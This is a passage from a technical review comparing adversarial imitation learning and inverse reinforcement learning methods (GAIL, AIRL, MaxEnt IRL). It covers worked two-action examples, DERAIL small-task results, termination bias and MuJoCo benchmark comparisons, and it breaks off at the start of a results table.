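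Image GANs don't need reinforcement learning, because the effect of each pixel on D can be calculated by differentiation. In GAIL, an action affects D partly through the states that follow, and that effect can't be calculated the same way because the environment is a black box. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020), which applies GAIL to highway driving, gives this as the reason for the TRPO step. TRPO adds up the rewards that follow each action and makes actions with high totals more likely. An action that brings a robot back to states the expert visits can therefore become more likely even if it never appears in the demonstrations.

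GAIL needs few demonstrations and avoids the repeated inner loop, but it still takes a lot of practice. For most of their simulated robots, Ho and Ermon ran 500 rounds of 50,000 state-action pairs each, or 25 million pairs in total, to imitate as few as four demonstrations of about 50 pairs each. TRPO needed a comparable amount of practice to train the expert from the true reward.

### Why the policy has to move in small steps

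In the two-action example, the reward changes as the learner changes. The table gives the ideal discriminator for several learners, the resulting rewards, and each learner's Jensen–Shannon divergence from the expert's 80 to 20 split.

| Learner's share of A | D(A) | D(B) | Reward for A | Reward for B | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.101 |
| 70% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.013 |
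| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.10 | 0.020 |
| 100% | 0.44 | 1 | 0.59 | unlimited | 0.150 |

At 50%, A earns more than B, which is the right direction. But if the learner treats these rewards as fixed and maximises them, it will always choose A, and it ends up further from the expert than it started. The incentive then reverses. B now appears only in the expert's data, so the ideal discriminator is certain that any B came from the expert, and the reward for B has no upper limit. A learner that again maximises its reward switches to always choosing B, and then back to A, without ever settling at 80%. (If it learns only from its own samples and has stopped trying B completely, it stays stuck at A, because it never collects the reward for B.)

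Small steps avoid this. Suppose TRPO limits each update to a KL divergence of 0.01. The learner can then move from 50% to about 57% in one step, after which the discriminator updates and the gap between the two rewards shrinks. Four steps bring the learner to about 77%. If every step is full-sized, the learner then moves back and forth within a few points of 80%.

Ho and Ermon justify TRPO by the noise in the policy's gradient estimates, but the example has no noise and still needs small steps. Arenz and Neumann (2020) give a more basic reason in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*. The discriminator's reward is specific to the current policy and quickly becomes invalid if the policy changes too much. They note that convergence proofs for adversarial methods in general cover only small policy updates. These proofs also assume that the discriminator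 is trained to its optimum in every round, while GAIL gives it a single gradient step. A discriminator with its values from the 50% learner would still favour A after the learner had passed 80%.

When the policy matches the expert perfectly, D is 0.5 for both actions and both earn ln 2, the reward that Ho and Ermon's penalty favours. The policy now has the expert's four-to-one preference for A, but the reward no longer reflects it, so a new learner trained from scratch on this final reward would have no reason to prefer either action.

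A discriminator output near 0.5 doesn't establish that the learner matches the expert, because the discriminator may be missing the difference. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table game with a ball, reports a GAIL run in which the learner played poorly even though the discriminator's accuracy was only 55–60% and its loss was about 0.68, close to the ln 2 ≈ 0.69 of pure guessing. The discriminator received one moment at a time, so it couldn't detect patterns that unfold over several moments. It had still learned something useful, since its output fell steadily as the player's distance from the ball increased.

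### MaxEnt IRL as a special kind of GAN

In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) showed that guided cost learning, the sampling version of MaxEnt IRL, is equivalent to a GAN with a particular discriminator.

The best discriminator for whole trajectories is p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)), where p is the expert's distribution and q is the learner's. An image generator usually can't report how likely it was to produce a given image, so the discriminator in an ordinary GAN has to learn this ratio as a whole. A policy does report the probability of each action, which means that the program can fill in q and learn only p. Giving p the MaxEnt form leads to

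D(τ) = (exp(R(τ)) / Z) / (exp(R(τ)) / Z + q(τ)).

As in guided cost learning, the transition probabilities cancel. Finn and colleagues then trained this formula, on paper, as an ordinary classifier with R and Z adjustable. The best value of Z turns out to be the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function, and with that value, the gradient for the reward equals the MaxEnt IRL gradient. They train the generator on log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to

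R(τ) − log Z − log q(τ).

Its average is the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, apart from the constant log Z, so the policy solves the same soft reinforcement learning problem as in MaxEnt IRL.

In the two-action example, the best classifier has exp(r_A) / Z = 0.8 and exp(r_B) / Z = 0.2, so the reward gap is ln 4. These values are the same for any learner that tries both actions. D(A) still falls from 0.62 to 0.47 as the learner's share of A rises from 50% to 90%, but only because q changes, and q is already available to the program. GAIL's discriminator has to relearn q in every round. Finn and colleagues suggested that training might be much more stable when the best reward doesn't depend on the learner, but their paper is theoretical and they didn't test this.

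They also concluded that GAIL trains its policy on a cost learned through MaxEnt IRL, but that this cost is hidden in the discriminator and cannot be recovered. But their proof covers only the special discriminator, and GAIL's discriminator is unrestricted. Ho and Ermon's derivation supports the weaker claim that GAIL solves MCE IRL with an added penalty. This penalty makes the reward flat when the learner matches the expert.

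### How AIRL keeps a reward

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) put the idea into practice in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When they built the version that classifies whole trajectories, it failed on all but the simplest of their benchmark tasks, because the discriminator overfitted and gave the policy a poor signal. Their own method, AIRL, classifies single state-action pairs:

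D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

Here f is a neural network, and π(a | s) comes directly from the policy. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which equals f(s, a) − log π(a | s).

When the learner matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL, but this now requires exp(f) to equal the expert's action probability. In the two-action example, f is ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for A and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for B. The gap is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, the same as in MaxEnt IRL, so f still contains the expert's preference even though D is constant.

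AIRL can also tolerate larger steps. If f has its ideal values and the 50% learner fully maximises the average of f − log π, it goes straight to 80%, because log π changes along with the policy. This no longer holds if a program calculates f − log π once and treats the results as fixed rewards. The rewards would be 0.47 for A and −0.92 for B, and maximising them would again lead to always choosing A.

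Arenz and Neumann consider AIRL a non-adversarial method for this reason, and they prove that it converges without small policy updates, as long as each update improves the policy on the current reward. They also dispute its original justification. Fu and colleagues presented AIRL as a form of MCE IRL, with matching gradients, but Arenz and Neumann show that the gradients coincide only after convergence, and only if the learner matches the demonstrations perfectly. In a task with many states, the ideal discriminator gives

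exp(f(s, a)) = π_E(a | s) · ρ_E(s) / ρ_π(s),

where π_E is the expert's policy and the last factor compares how often the expert and the learner visit the state. Until they visit every state equally often, f therefore depends on the learner as well as the expert. In the two-action example there is only one state, so the problem never appears.

Even at a perfect match, f is usually the *advantage* rather than the reward the expert was pursuing. The advantage measures how good an action is, including everything that follows, compared with the soft value of the state. In the RiskyPath example where the expert takes the safe road nine times in ten, f would be ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 for "safe", ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30 for "shortcut" and 0 for "onward". None of these numbers is specifically about the goal or the pit, so f would still discourage the shortcut if someone filled in the pit.

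To separate the reward from these knock-on effects, Fu and colleagues split the network into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The h terms are a form of *reward shaping*. Without discounting, entering a state adds its h and leaving it subtracts the same value, so the h terms along a path cancel except at its two ends. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding such terms doesn't change which policy is best. The network h can therefore absorb the effects of later states, leaving g to represent the reward. At the optimum, g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the transitions are deterministic, and the states are suitably connected. Gleave and Toyer emphasise that AIRL's main theorems require deterministic transitions. RiskyPath's transitions aren't deterministic, so the theorems give no guarantee for it.

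*Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (Barde, Roy and colleagues, 2020) replaces exp(f) with a second policy, trains the discriminator, and copies this second policy into the learner. The method has no reinforcement learning step, because training the discriminator already produces the next policy. In theory, it is exact for whole trajectories. The single-step version assumes that the learner and the expert visit the same states equally often, which Barde and colleagues acknowledge is wrong until the learner has recovered the expert's policy.

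### Other divergences

In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) developed f-MAX, which replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence with other f-divergences. Each f-divergence averages a different convex function of the ratio ρ_E / ρ_π. The reverse-KL version, which Ni and colleagues compared with MaxEnt IRL as f-MAX-RKL, is equivalent to AIRL. AIRL therefore minimises a reverse KL divergence over state-action pairs, although the MaxEnt IRL problem that motivated it uses the forward KL divergence over trajectories.

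In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) developed a similar framework at the same time. They argued for using the reverse KL divergence when an expert does a task in several ways. If a driver sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a learner that tries to cover both may steer down the middle. They found that behavioural cloning and GAIL often blend behaviours in this way.

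The choice of divergence also determines how the policy's reward depends on the discriminator, and papers don't all use "GAIL" for the same formula. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe GAIL's reward as only discouraging the learner from doing something more often than the expert. That is true of log D, which many programs use and which is almost flat where the learner does something far too rarely. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the reward as only encouraging the learner to do what it does too rarely. That is true of the original formula, −log(1 − D), which is almost flat where the learner does something far too often.

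Ghasemipour and colleagues also built FAIRL, a version of AIRL for the forward KL divergence, to test whether the direction of the divergence explains why adversarial methods outperform behavioural cloning. On four simulated robots, with three seeds per setting, AIRL and FAIRL both beat cloning by a wide margin. With four demonstrations on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the average returns were 8,043 for AIRL, 7,924 for FAIRL and −62 for cloning. They concluded that matching the states the expert visits matters most, and that either AIRL or FAIRL could perform better than the other with enough tuning. But each expert was a single trained policy, so the test shows little about demonstrations that mix several behaviours.

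FAIRL's success is somewhat puzzling because, in the two-action example, it gives the 50% learner a reward of −0.75 for A and 0.37 for B, which pushes the learner away from A, the action it should take more often. The average reward equals the negative of the forward KL divergence if the discriminator stays optimal as the policy changes, but a policy update against a fixed discriminator can still move the policy away from the expert's. The robot results are evidence that FAIRL works on those tasks, but they don't show that the theory explains why it works.

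### Where the methods differ

MaxEnt IRL, GAIL and AIRL all train a policy to match the expert's behaviour, but they differ in how they measure the mismatch, how long they train the policy between reward updates, and what they keep after training.

| Method | Divergence | Policy training per reward update | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular MCE IRL | Forward KL over trajectories | Full soft value iteration | Reward and policy |
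| Neural MaxEnt IRL (Ni and colleagues) | Forward KL over trajectories | Ten episodes of SAC | Reward and policy |
| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon over state-action pairs | One TRPO step | Policy |
| AIRL | Reverse KL over state-action pairs | A policy update by any method | Advantage or reward, and policy |

The training schedules of the two families are more similar than a reader would expect from their descriptions. Ho and Ermon noticed that GAIL and guided cost learning both alternate between improving the policy and fitting a cost, although their derivations are completely different.

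If data were unlimited, the networks could represent the expert, and training reached the optimum, MaxEnt IRL and GAIL (with λ at zero) would both reproduce the expert's policy and get the same score on a single task. Any gap between their benchmark scores must come from practical limits, such as too few demonstrations, noisy updates, a discriminator that lags behind the policy, or a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm.

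## Small test tasks and the effect of episode length

Tabular MaxEnt IRL can only run on small tasks, so any direct comparison with GAIL has to use small tasks. Freire and colleagues built the DERAIL suite partly for such comparisons. Each of its ten tasks tests one ability or exposes one known flaw. A method's failure on a task with three or four states is much easier to diagnose than a robot's failure to walk, which can have many causes at once.

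DERAIL tested the 2008 form of MaxEnt IRL, MCE IRL, behavioural cloning, two implementations of AIRL and three of GAIL. The GAIL implementations came from Stable Baselines, a general reinforcement learning library; from code published by Justin Fu, AIRL's first author; and from imitation, a library that two of the DERAIL authors helped write. Each program ran for 500,000 steps with 15 seeds. The team did no tuning and left most settings at their defaults, which may have favoured some programs over others.

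In DERAIL, an optimal expert supplied as many steps as the learner took, which for the five-step RiskyPath means 100,000 demonstrations. A shortage of data therefore can't explain the failures, but the results also don't show how well the methods work with only four demonstrations, the number Ho and Ermon used on some of their robots.

### The three tasks that the tabular methods could run

The tabular programs needed discrete states, discrete actions and fixed-length episodes. Only RiskyPath, Branching and InitShift meet these conditions and are small enough for the programs to handle.

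On RiskyPath, the task with the safe road and the shortcut, the tabular methods performed as theory predicts, with MCE IRL doing well and MaxEnt IRL doing badly. The original task is harsher than the shortened version used for the earlier arithmetic. Its episodes always last five steps, and an agent that reaches the goal or the pit stays there, collecting 1 or −100 at every remaining step. A lucky shortcut therefore earns one point more than the safe road. With the true rewards and no discounting, summing the 2008 formula over every sequence of states and actions gives the shortcut a probability of about 69%, compared with one in three in the shortened version. The causal formula still gives the shortcut almost no chance.

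GAIL and AIRL avoided this problem. Freire and colleagues attribute this to the methods evaluating individual state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories. If the expert never takes the shortcut, the data contain no "shortcut at the start" pairs, so a discriminator can learn to give that action a low score without modeling why the expert avoided it. The original MaxEnt IRL therefore did worse than GAIL on this task.

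In Branching, the agent chooses between two options ten times in a row, and any wrong choice leads to a dead end with no reward. An agent that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. Methods that learn from demonstrations generally did well, because they can copy the path instead of finding it themselves.

InitShift is a tree with two levels of left-or-right choices. The expert starts at the root and goes right twice, to the best leaf, which is worth 2. The learner starts one level down on the left branch, where going left earns 1 and going right costs 1. The demonstrations never reach this part of the tree, so they can't show which way to go. Methods that learned a reward for state-action pairs did worse than random, since the expert's data favours "right" everywhere. MaxEnt IRL, MCE IRL and a version of AIRL learned rewards for states only, and scored close to random.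 Their choice between the two leaves depended on the reward's random starting values. They did better than the state-action methods because their rewards left out actions, not because of maximum entropy, as the state-only AIRL result shows.

These three tasks don't support a general advantage for MaxEnt IRL over GAIL. One can't be solved from the demonstrations, one is easy for almost any method that learns from an expert, and the third is evidence against MaxEnt IRL.

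### The tasks they could not run

Five other tasks have continuous or noisy inputs, or too many states for a table. The comparison on these tasks covers GAIL, AIRL and cloning but leaves out the tabular methods.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Results |
|---|---|---|
| NoisyObs | Reach the centre of a 5 × 5 grid when 20 of its 22 inputs are noise | Cloning was near expert level; Stable Baselines' GAIL did much worse than the other two |
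| Parabola | Follow a randomly chosen curve | Most did well; cloning was near random, Stable Baselines' GAIL did poorly and Fu's AIRL did worse than random |
| LargestSum | Say which half of a list of 50 numbers has the larger sum | Cloning matched the expert; most other methods fell short |
| ProcGoal | Walk to a goal ten squares away on a large grid | Cloning matched the expert; most others scored lower and varied widely between seeds |
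| Sort | Sort four numbers by swapping pairs | Most did reasonably well; cloning failed, and Fu's GAIL could not run |

On Parabola, the imitation library's version of AIRL came close to the expert, while the version from Fu's code did worse than random. On ProcGoal, Fu's version did better. These gaps between two implementations of the same method are as large as most of the gaps between methods. The imitation library's GAIL also outperformed the Stable Baselines version on most tasks. Since some of the testers helped write imitation, and nobody tuned either program, this isn't good evidence that the Stable Baselines version is worse in general.

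### How the end of an episode biases the learner

Results from different versions of GAIL differed most on the remaining two tasks, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−. In both, the agent moves back and forth between two places for up to ten steps. From the second place it can also leave, which ends the episode. The reward for each step is 1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay for all ten steps, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave after two.

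The form of GAIL's reward matters here. D lies between 0 and 1, so the logarithms of both D and 1 − D are negative. The reward −log(1 − D) is therefore always positive, and the common alternative log D is always negative. Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for every pair. Without discounting, the totals are:

| Reward formula | Reward per step | Leave after two steps | Stay for ten steps |
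|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.69 | 1.39 | 6.93 |
| log D | −0.69 | −1.39 | −6.93 |
| log D − log(1 − D), used by AIRL | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first formula encourages the agent to prolong the episode because its rewards are always positive, and the second encourages it to end the episode because its rewards are always negative. This bias is present before the discriminator has learned anything about the expert. It comes from treating everything after the end of an episode as worth zero, which many programmers do without deciding to.

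Training the discriminator may not help. In EarlyTerm+, the expert never leaves. Suppose a learner already behaves like the expert, so that D is 0.5 for its usual steps, and its reward is log D. When it first has the chance to leave, nine steps remain, so staying earns a total of 9 × log 0.5 ≈ −6.24. Leaving earns log D for a single step, so the learner will leave unless the discriminator puts the probability that leaving came from the expert below 1 in 512.

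*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gave the corresponding example for −log(1 − D). The expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal. The learner goes to the second state, back to the first, to the second again, and then to the goal. For this learner, the ideal discriminator's D is 1/2 for the forward step, 2/3 for the final step and 0 for the backward step. In natural logarithms, the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With the usual discount factor γ of 0.99, the expert's direct route earns 1.78 and the loop earns 2.44. The backward step earns nothing because the expert never takes it, but the loop still earns more because it collects the forward reward twice. The direct route earns more only if γ is below about 0.73.

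The learner won't necessarily loop forever, because the rewards change as its behaviour changes. If it never reached the goal, an ideal discriminator would make the reward for the final step unlimited. But perfect imitation isn't stable either. When the learner copies the expert exactly, each of its two steps earns 0.69, so the direct route earns 1.38. Adding the loop raises that total to 2.05, even if the backward step earns nothing. GAIL's reward also becomes flatter as the learner approaches the expert, and once it is flat, only the length of the episode affects the total reward.

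### Opposite failures from three versions of GAIL

Freire and colleagues adapted EarlyTerm from this example, and their results match the derivation. The GAIL programs from the imitation and Stable Baselines libraries reached expert level on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while Fu's program did the reverse. Anyone who ran only one of the two tasks would have concluded that whichever programs did badly on it had a bug and the rest worked.

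Failures on EarlyTerm− can be severe. A random policy lasts 3.9 steps on average, compared with 2 for the expert and 10 for a policy that never leaves. On a scale where the random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, a policy that never leaves scores about −3.3. Freire and colleagues raised scores below −1 to −1 on this task to keep them comparable with those on the other tasks, so their summary understates how badly the worst programs did.

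Kostrikov and colleagues found the same effect on much larger tasks, including Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. Hopper's true reward includes a bonus for every step it stays up. They fixed the output of an untrained discriminator at 0.5 and gave the learner no demonstrations. With the reward −log(1 − D), the learner reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's and higher than behavioural cloning's in the same test. A good part of a GAIL score on Hopper may therefore come from the sign of the reward rather than from what the discriminator has learned.

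The same sign hurt performance on tasks where a simulated Kuka robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. People wearing virtual-reality headsets recorded 600 demonstrations. With −log(1 − D) as the reward and no special treatment of the end of an episode, the learner failed completely.

AIRL's reward can take either sign, so an untrained discriminator does no harm. But early in training, a discriminator can easily distinguish an unskilled learner from the expert. If D is 0.1, AIRL's reward is −2.2 per step, and the learner can reduce its total penalty by ending the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues saw such early termination in tasks with a survival bonus.

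Inverse reinforcement learning without a discriminator can also have this problem. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes agents that "stay alive" to collect positive rewards and so never finish a manipulation task. For a method called CSIL, it fixes this by subtracting an upper bound on the reward, so that every step is penalized. This makes sense for a task that ends in success, but on Hopper, where an episode ends when the robot falls, the same shift would push the robot to fall sooner.

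MaxEnt IRL can in principle learn the right sign for the reward. Adding a constant c to the reward of every step multiplies the weight of a ten-step trajectory by exp(10c) and that of a two-step trajectory by exp(2c). Fitting the reward therefore lowers c if the demonstrations are short and raises it if they are long. This works only when the reward function can take both signs and the program can handle episodes of different lengths, which DERAIL's tabular versions could not.

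### Removing the bias and removing the clue

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to learn a reward for the time after the episode ends. They treat the end as entering an *absorbing state*, which the agent can never leave, and add one extra input to the discriminator that is 1 in this state and 0 elsewhere. All the other inputs are set to zero there. The value of the last real step then becomes

R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + Σ γ^(t−T) r(s_absorbing), summed over all t > T.

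In EarlyTerm with an untrained discriminator, an agent that leaves after two steps now also collects 0.69 for each of the remaining eight steps, for a total of 6.93, the same as an agent that stays. As training goes on, the discriminator can learn whether the expert tends to finish early and reward the absorbing state accordingly. The infinite sum of discounted absorbing-state rewards has a closed form, γ r(s_absorbing) / (1 − γ), but using it directly made training much less stable than letting the learner estimate the value step by step. With the full remedy, the Kuka arm quickly learned the task that it had failed to learn with the biased version.

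Kostrikov and colleagues' correction treats all methods more equally, but the end of an episode still gives information about the goal, because benchmark designers usually end episodes at success or failure. The documentation of the imitation library points out that a learner can solve two popular tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a hill, by learning a single bit of information: whether the reward is positive or negative. After the correction, every method can exploit that bit equally well, so these tasks still show little about whether any of them can learn a more complex goal.

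Fixing the length of every episode removes both the bias and the clue. If all episodes last ten steps, adding a constant to the reward at each step changes every policy's total by the same amount, so it can't change which policy is best. By default, the imitation library blocks training GAIL or AIRL on tasks with variable length, though users can override the check. Its developers say this may be appropriate when the ending is trivial and the target behaviour is complex, such as a robot solving a Rubik's cube in an episode that ends if the robot falls over. Even then the ending gives the learner some help, so they want users to disclose the variable length prominently.

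Freire and colleagues' tasks are now part of seals, a toolkit that also contains "renovated" versions of popular benchmarks. The renovated robot tasks have fixed-length episodes, and the agent's observations include everything the true reward depends on but leave out direct clues to it, such as a running score. According to the package page, *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, Atari episodes now also have constant length, but most of the games still display the score on the screen.

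GAIL can do well on tasks with fixed-length episodes, so it doesn't need termination bias to work. The imitation library's *Benchmark Summary* gives results for five such robot tasks from seals, with ten runs per task. GAIL's mean normalised return is 0.94, behavioural cloning's is 0.93 and AIRL's is 0.79. GAIL was least reliable on Swimmer, where it averaged 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and AIRL scored only 0.46 on Walker2d, a two-legged robot. GAIL's results are less impressive given that behavioural cloning did about as well. The comparison doesn't include MaxEnt IRL or MCE IRL.

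### MCE IRL and AIRL on slightly harder tasks

MCE IRL, the causal version, succeeded on RiskyPath, but Gleave and Habryka found that it was not reliable on a 9 × 9 grid, even though the grid is small enough for its table. The grid's squares contain dirt, grass, lava, gold or silver, and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. The demonstrations, including the expert's mistakes, came from the same noisy decision model that MCE IRL assumes.

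MCE IRL struggled because it had no features showing which squares were alike, so it had to learn a separate reward for every square. A few demonstrations visit only some of the squares often enough to be informative. With a feature such as "lava", the algorithm could have learned from one stretch of lava to avoid the rest. Even in the best of five runs, it needed at least 50 demonstrations to find a good policy, and several runs still had negative total reward after 100.

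A variant that shared information between tasks did far better. Gleave and Habryka defined three reward functions that differed only in the value of gold and silver. For each of the two related tasks, the algorithm had 1,000 demonstrations. The variant adds a penalty,

(λ/2) ‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²,

which pulls the reward weights θᵢ for each task towards the average over all tasks, θ̄. It found a near-optimal policy in all five runs after two demonstrations of the new task. Simply pooling the demonstrations from all three tasks did not work nearly as well. When the target was an expert who wanted only gold or only silver, the pooled version never earned a positive total. The maximum-entropy principle was the same in each case, so the poor single-task result reflects how little the demonstrations revealed about each square. It is a reason to doubt that MCE IRL always needs few demonstrations, but Gleave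 and Habryka didn't run GAIL on the grid, and GAIL might have struggled as well.

The second test used AIRL on a continuous task in which a car sits in a valley between two hilltops, each with a flag. Touching the goal flag gives a reward of 100, touching the decoy gives −100, and either one ends the episode. AIRL found a near-optimal policy when the goal was always on the same side, but when the goal changed sides at random between episodes, it couldn't find a good policy reliably even with 100 demonstrations.

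Gleave and Habryka suggest that AIRL works well only when the expert has one mode of behaviour. They compare this failure with *mode collapse*, in which an image GAN produces only a few kinds of picture. Their explanation is plausible but untested. The car's observations included the positions of both flags, so a policy only had to learn which flag was the goal, and the expert wasn't choosing between two equally good routes. Variable episode length is another possible explanation. A policy that had mainly learned to end its episode could touch either flag, and because the goal was on a random side, it would pick the wrong one about half the time. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it came a few months before Kostrikov and colleagues described the bias.

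AIRL's reward was also hard to reuse. Gleave and Habryka trained new policies on the finished reward with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm related to TRPO. Training failed from most random starting points, even where the policy that AIRL had trained alongside the reward performed well. They concluded that the reward had often overfitted to that policy. A new policy visits other states while learning the task, and the reward may be badly wrong there.

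### What carries over to larger tasks

A failure on a small task is informative about a large one when the same cause is present in both. Termination bias can affect both small and large tasks because it needs only a reward with a fixed sign and episodes that can end early. Kostrikov and colleagues found it on a hopping robot and a robot arm. Any comparison on robots that can fall over therefore has to account for this bias before its scores are much use for judging MaxEnt IRL or GAIL.

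MaxEnt IRL's failure on RiskyPath may not extend to Ni and colleagues' neural version. The inner loop of that version, SAC, averages the values of possible outcomes, as MCE IRL does, so it should not overvalue a shortcut that pays off only by luck.

Good results on small tasks carry over to larger ones even less well. In DERAIL, behavioural cloning matched the expert at walking to a goal on a grid but scored near random at following a curve, so the choice of small tasks largely determines which method looks best. MCE IRL solved a four-state task with a very large number of demonstrations but did poorly with 100 demonstrations on an 81-square grid, which is still far smaller than a robot control task. Small tasks also leave out much of what makes neural versions hard to train, such as a reward network that gives unreliable values in states it hasn't seen. Neither DERAIL nor Gleave and Habryka's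 experiments compared MaxEnt IRL with GAIL on continuous control, where Ni and colleagues reported an advantage.

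## Results on simulated robot tasks

Ni and colleagues measured the advantage they reported on robots simulated in MuJoCo, the physics simulator used for most of this field's benchmarks. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, Ant has four, and Humanoid has two legs and two arms. The true reward is mainly for moving forward, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. HalfCheetah's episodes always last the full 1,000. The other robots' episodes can end early, usually because the robot falls, and their true reward includes a bonus for every step they stay up. For Hopper, Walker2d and Ant the bonus is 1 per step, so a robot that stands still for a whole episode gets a return of about 1,000.

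### GAIL's original results

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on these five robots and on four easier tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum, driving a car up a hill, and reaching a target with a simulated arm. They trained an expert for each task with TRPO on the true reward, recorded data sets of several sizes from each expert, and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

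GAIL beat every baseline on the pole, pendulum and car tasks. It almost always scored at least 0.7 on the five robots, whatever the amount of data. On Humanoid, it matched the expert with every data set, while behavioural cloning never got above 0.6. Cloning reached satisfactory scores on the other four robots with enough demonstrations, and on the reaching task it needed fewer than GAIL.

The baselines, which did not include MaxEnt IRL, were behavioural cloning and two older methods that use weighted sums of fixed features as rewards. One, feature expectation matching, is based on Abbeel and Ng's work and makes the learner's average features as close as possible to the expert's. The other, game-theoretic apprenticeship learning, minimises the learner's worst shortfall on any single feature. On the Ant task, both older methods did worse than choosing actions at random.

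These two baselines used the same policy network, TRPO updates and amount of practice as GAIL, so the experiment is good evidence that an unrestricted reward function helps. But the neural version of MaxEnt IRL also has an unrestricted reward function, and Ho and Ermon did not run its closest relative at the time, guided cost learning. They expected guided cost learning to need less practice than GAIL because it fits a model of the robot's dynamics, but noted that it works only if simple linear models describe those dynamics well.

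### The main evidence for MaxEnt IRL

Ni and colleagues used SAC to train experts on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. They gave each method 1, 4 or 16 of the best expert trajectories and ran every setting with three seeds. The table gives the learner's final return as a fraction of the expert's, so 0 here means a return of zero, not the score of a random policy.

| Robot | MaxEnt IRL with 1 / 4 / 16 demonstrations | f-MAX-RKL with 1 / 4 / 16 demonstrations |
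|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.93 / 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.94 / 0.93 / 0.91 |
| Walker2d | 0.88 / 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.49 / 0.49 / 0.47 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.95 / 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.71 / 0.41 / 0.65 |
| Ant | 0.54 / 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.60 / 0.65 / 0.62 |

This comparison includes f-MAX-RKL but not GAIL. The two methods are closely related and use the same kind of unrestricted discriminator, but f-MAX-RKL computes the reward from the discriminator's output with a different formula, log D − log(1 − D). The table therefore supports a claim about f-MAX-RKL, and extending that claim to GAIL is a guess.

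MaxEnt IRL and f-MAX-RKL get similar returns on Hopper, but MaxEnt IRL gets nearly twice the return on Walker2d. With four Walker2d demonstrations, the returns were 4,697 ± 852 for MaxEnt IRL and 2,628 ± 549 for f-MAX-RKL. If those spreads mostly reflect differences between seeds, the gap is about 3.5 times its standard error. f-MAX-RKL did no better with 16 demonstrations than with one, so a shortage of data can't explain its lower return.

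The HalfCheetah results are harder to interpret because f-MAX-RKL's score falls from 0.71 with one demonstration to 0.41 with four, then rises to 0.65 with 16, although more data shouldn't hurt performance. Its return with four demonstrations was 4,921 ± 2,996, which suggests that at least one run performed very poorly. With one and 16 demonstrations, the returns were 8,688 ± 634 and 8,109 ± 1,187.

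On Ant, three seeds are too few to rank the two methods reliably when there is only one demonstration. MaxEnt IRL's return was 3,179 ± 2,721 and f-MAX-RKL's was 3,585 ± 256. Two runs near 4,750 and one near zero would produce the MaxEnt IRL result. If that is what happened, MaxEnt IRL is better when it works but less reliable, though three more seeds could easily change the order. With 16 demonstrations, MaxEnt IRL was clearly ahead, at 4,785 ± 482 against 3,654 ± 404.

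Ni and colleagues ran GAIL in other experiments. In one, the learner had no demonstrations and had to make the fingertip of a simulated arm visit positions with specified frequencies. They reported that the baselines in general converged unstably and that versions of their own method, f-IRL, performed best. In a simpler version with a moving point, every method converged, though they described only MaxEnt IRL as slightly unstable. In the experiments that included both GAIL and MaxEnt IRL, they did not report that MaxEnt IRL performed better.

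### Comparisons that include GAIL

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, provide the more direct test. Their method, ML-IRL, looks for the reward whose best soft policy makes the expert's actions most likely:

maximise E_expert[Σₜ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)],

where π_θ is the policy that maximises the reward r_θ plus entropy. They proved that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, this problem and MCE IRL are two forms of the same problem (each is the other's dual) with the same optimal value. For a neural reward, the gradient is the same as in MaxEnt IRL. ML-IRL is therefore MaxEnt IRL in all but name.

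In *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a newer version. Their program trains SAC for ten episodes and then makes one small update to the reward, the same schedule as Ni and colleagues' MaxEnt IRL.

Both teams gave every method a single expert trajectory and used SAC throughout. The 2022 averages are over six seeds, and the 2025 averages are over three. The table shows the returns converted to fractions of the expert's return.

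| Robot | GAIL, 2022 | ML-IRL with state-only reward, 2022 | ML-IRL with state-action reward, 2022 | GAIL, 2025 | ML-IRL, 2025 |
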